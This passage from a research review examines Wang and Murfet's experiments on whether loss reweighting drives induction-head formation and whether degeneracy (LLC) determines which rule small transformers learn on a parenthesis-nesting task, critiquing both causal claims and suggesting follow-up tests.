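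They multiplied the loss on tokens far along this component by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models at each setting for about 20,000 steps. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost never formed. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and had higher prefix-matching scores. Models with the normal weight of 1 usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. Previous-token scores followed a similar pattern.

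These outcomes are attention scores, so errors in the sampler can't have produced them, although the sampler selected the tokens. The susceptibilities are consistent with these results. In the first model with a weight of 0, the second component accounted for 0.98% of the variance, compared with 2.96% at the normal weight.

The reweighting also had side effects. Setting the weight to 0 changed the heads' susceptibilities to word parts, numbers and opening brackets, and gave the highest loss on ordinary text. Models with extra weight also did worse on ordinary text than those with the normal weight.

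The experiment shows that these tokens drive the formation of induction heads, but it doesn't show that susceptibilities are needed to find the tokens. Lee and colleagues selected similar tokens with a simple rule based on repeated pairs. Wang and Murfet didn't compare their selection with such a rule or with random tokens. Calculating the susceptibilities also took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

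They also didn't look for plateaus in the LLC curves of the retrained models, which would test the stages more directly. If the fall in LM3 and the rise in LM4 depend on the induction circuit, they should shrink or disappear in the models without induction heads, and come earlier in the models with extra weight. If the curve stayed the same, those stages would need another explanation.

### Does degeneracy cause development?

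Wang and Murfet's second experiment comes closest to testing a causal role for degeneracy. They trained small transformers to judge whether strings of parentheses are correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of each symbol but aren't correctly nested. A network can classify all its training data correctly either by checking the nesting or just by comparing the two counts, and its answers on the omitted strings show which rule it learned.

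Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so the free energy formula favours the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find strings that should raise the LLC of one rule more than the other. They then replaced some of the incorrect strings in the training data with strings similar to these. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. "Almost equal" strings have counts of opening and closing parentheses that differ by two, and tend to have too many closing parentheses early. They estimated the LLCs of 15 existing networks on each dataset, then trained 100 new networks per dataset.

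| Training data | LLC of the nesting rule | LLC of the counting rule | Mean accuracy on the missing strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| With more almost nested strings | Rises substantially | Hardly changes | 0.004 |
| With more almost equal strings | Falls strongly | Falls less | 0.497 |

An accuracy near 0 means the networks count, and an accuracy near 1 means they check nesting. With more almost nested strings, all 100 networks learned to count, as predicted. The almost equal strings also moved the networks in the intended direction, but not for the intended reason. They should have raised the LLC of the counting rule, but they lowered both LLCs. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for the linear approximation.

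The results show that LLC estimates can help researchers choose data that change what a network learns. They don't isolate degeneracy as the cause, because new strings also change the gradient at every step and could make one rule quicker to learn. The strength of the effect also doesn't fit the theory. With 200,000 training strings, an LLC difference of 1 should multiply the posterior odds by about 200,000, so nearly all networks should learn the same rule unless the two LLCs are almost equal. But on the original data, some networks learned one rule and some learned the other.

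To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change a solution's degeneracy while keeping the data the same. They could replace a weight with a power of another weight, as in Lau and colleagues' lookup table example. That also changes the gradients, so they would have to adjust the learning rate of the affected weights until both versions learned at a similar speed. If the two versions still developed differently, degeneracy would be a more plausible cause.
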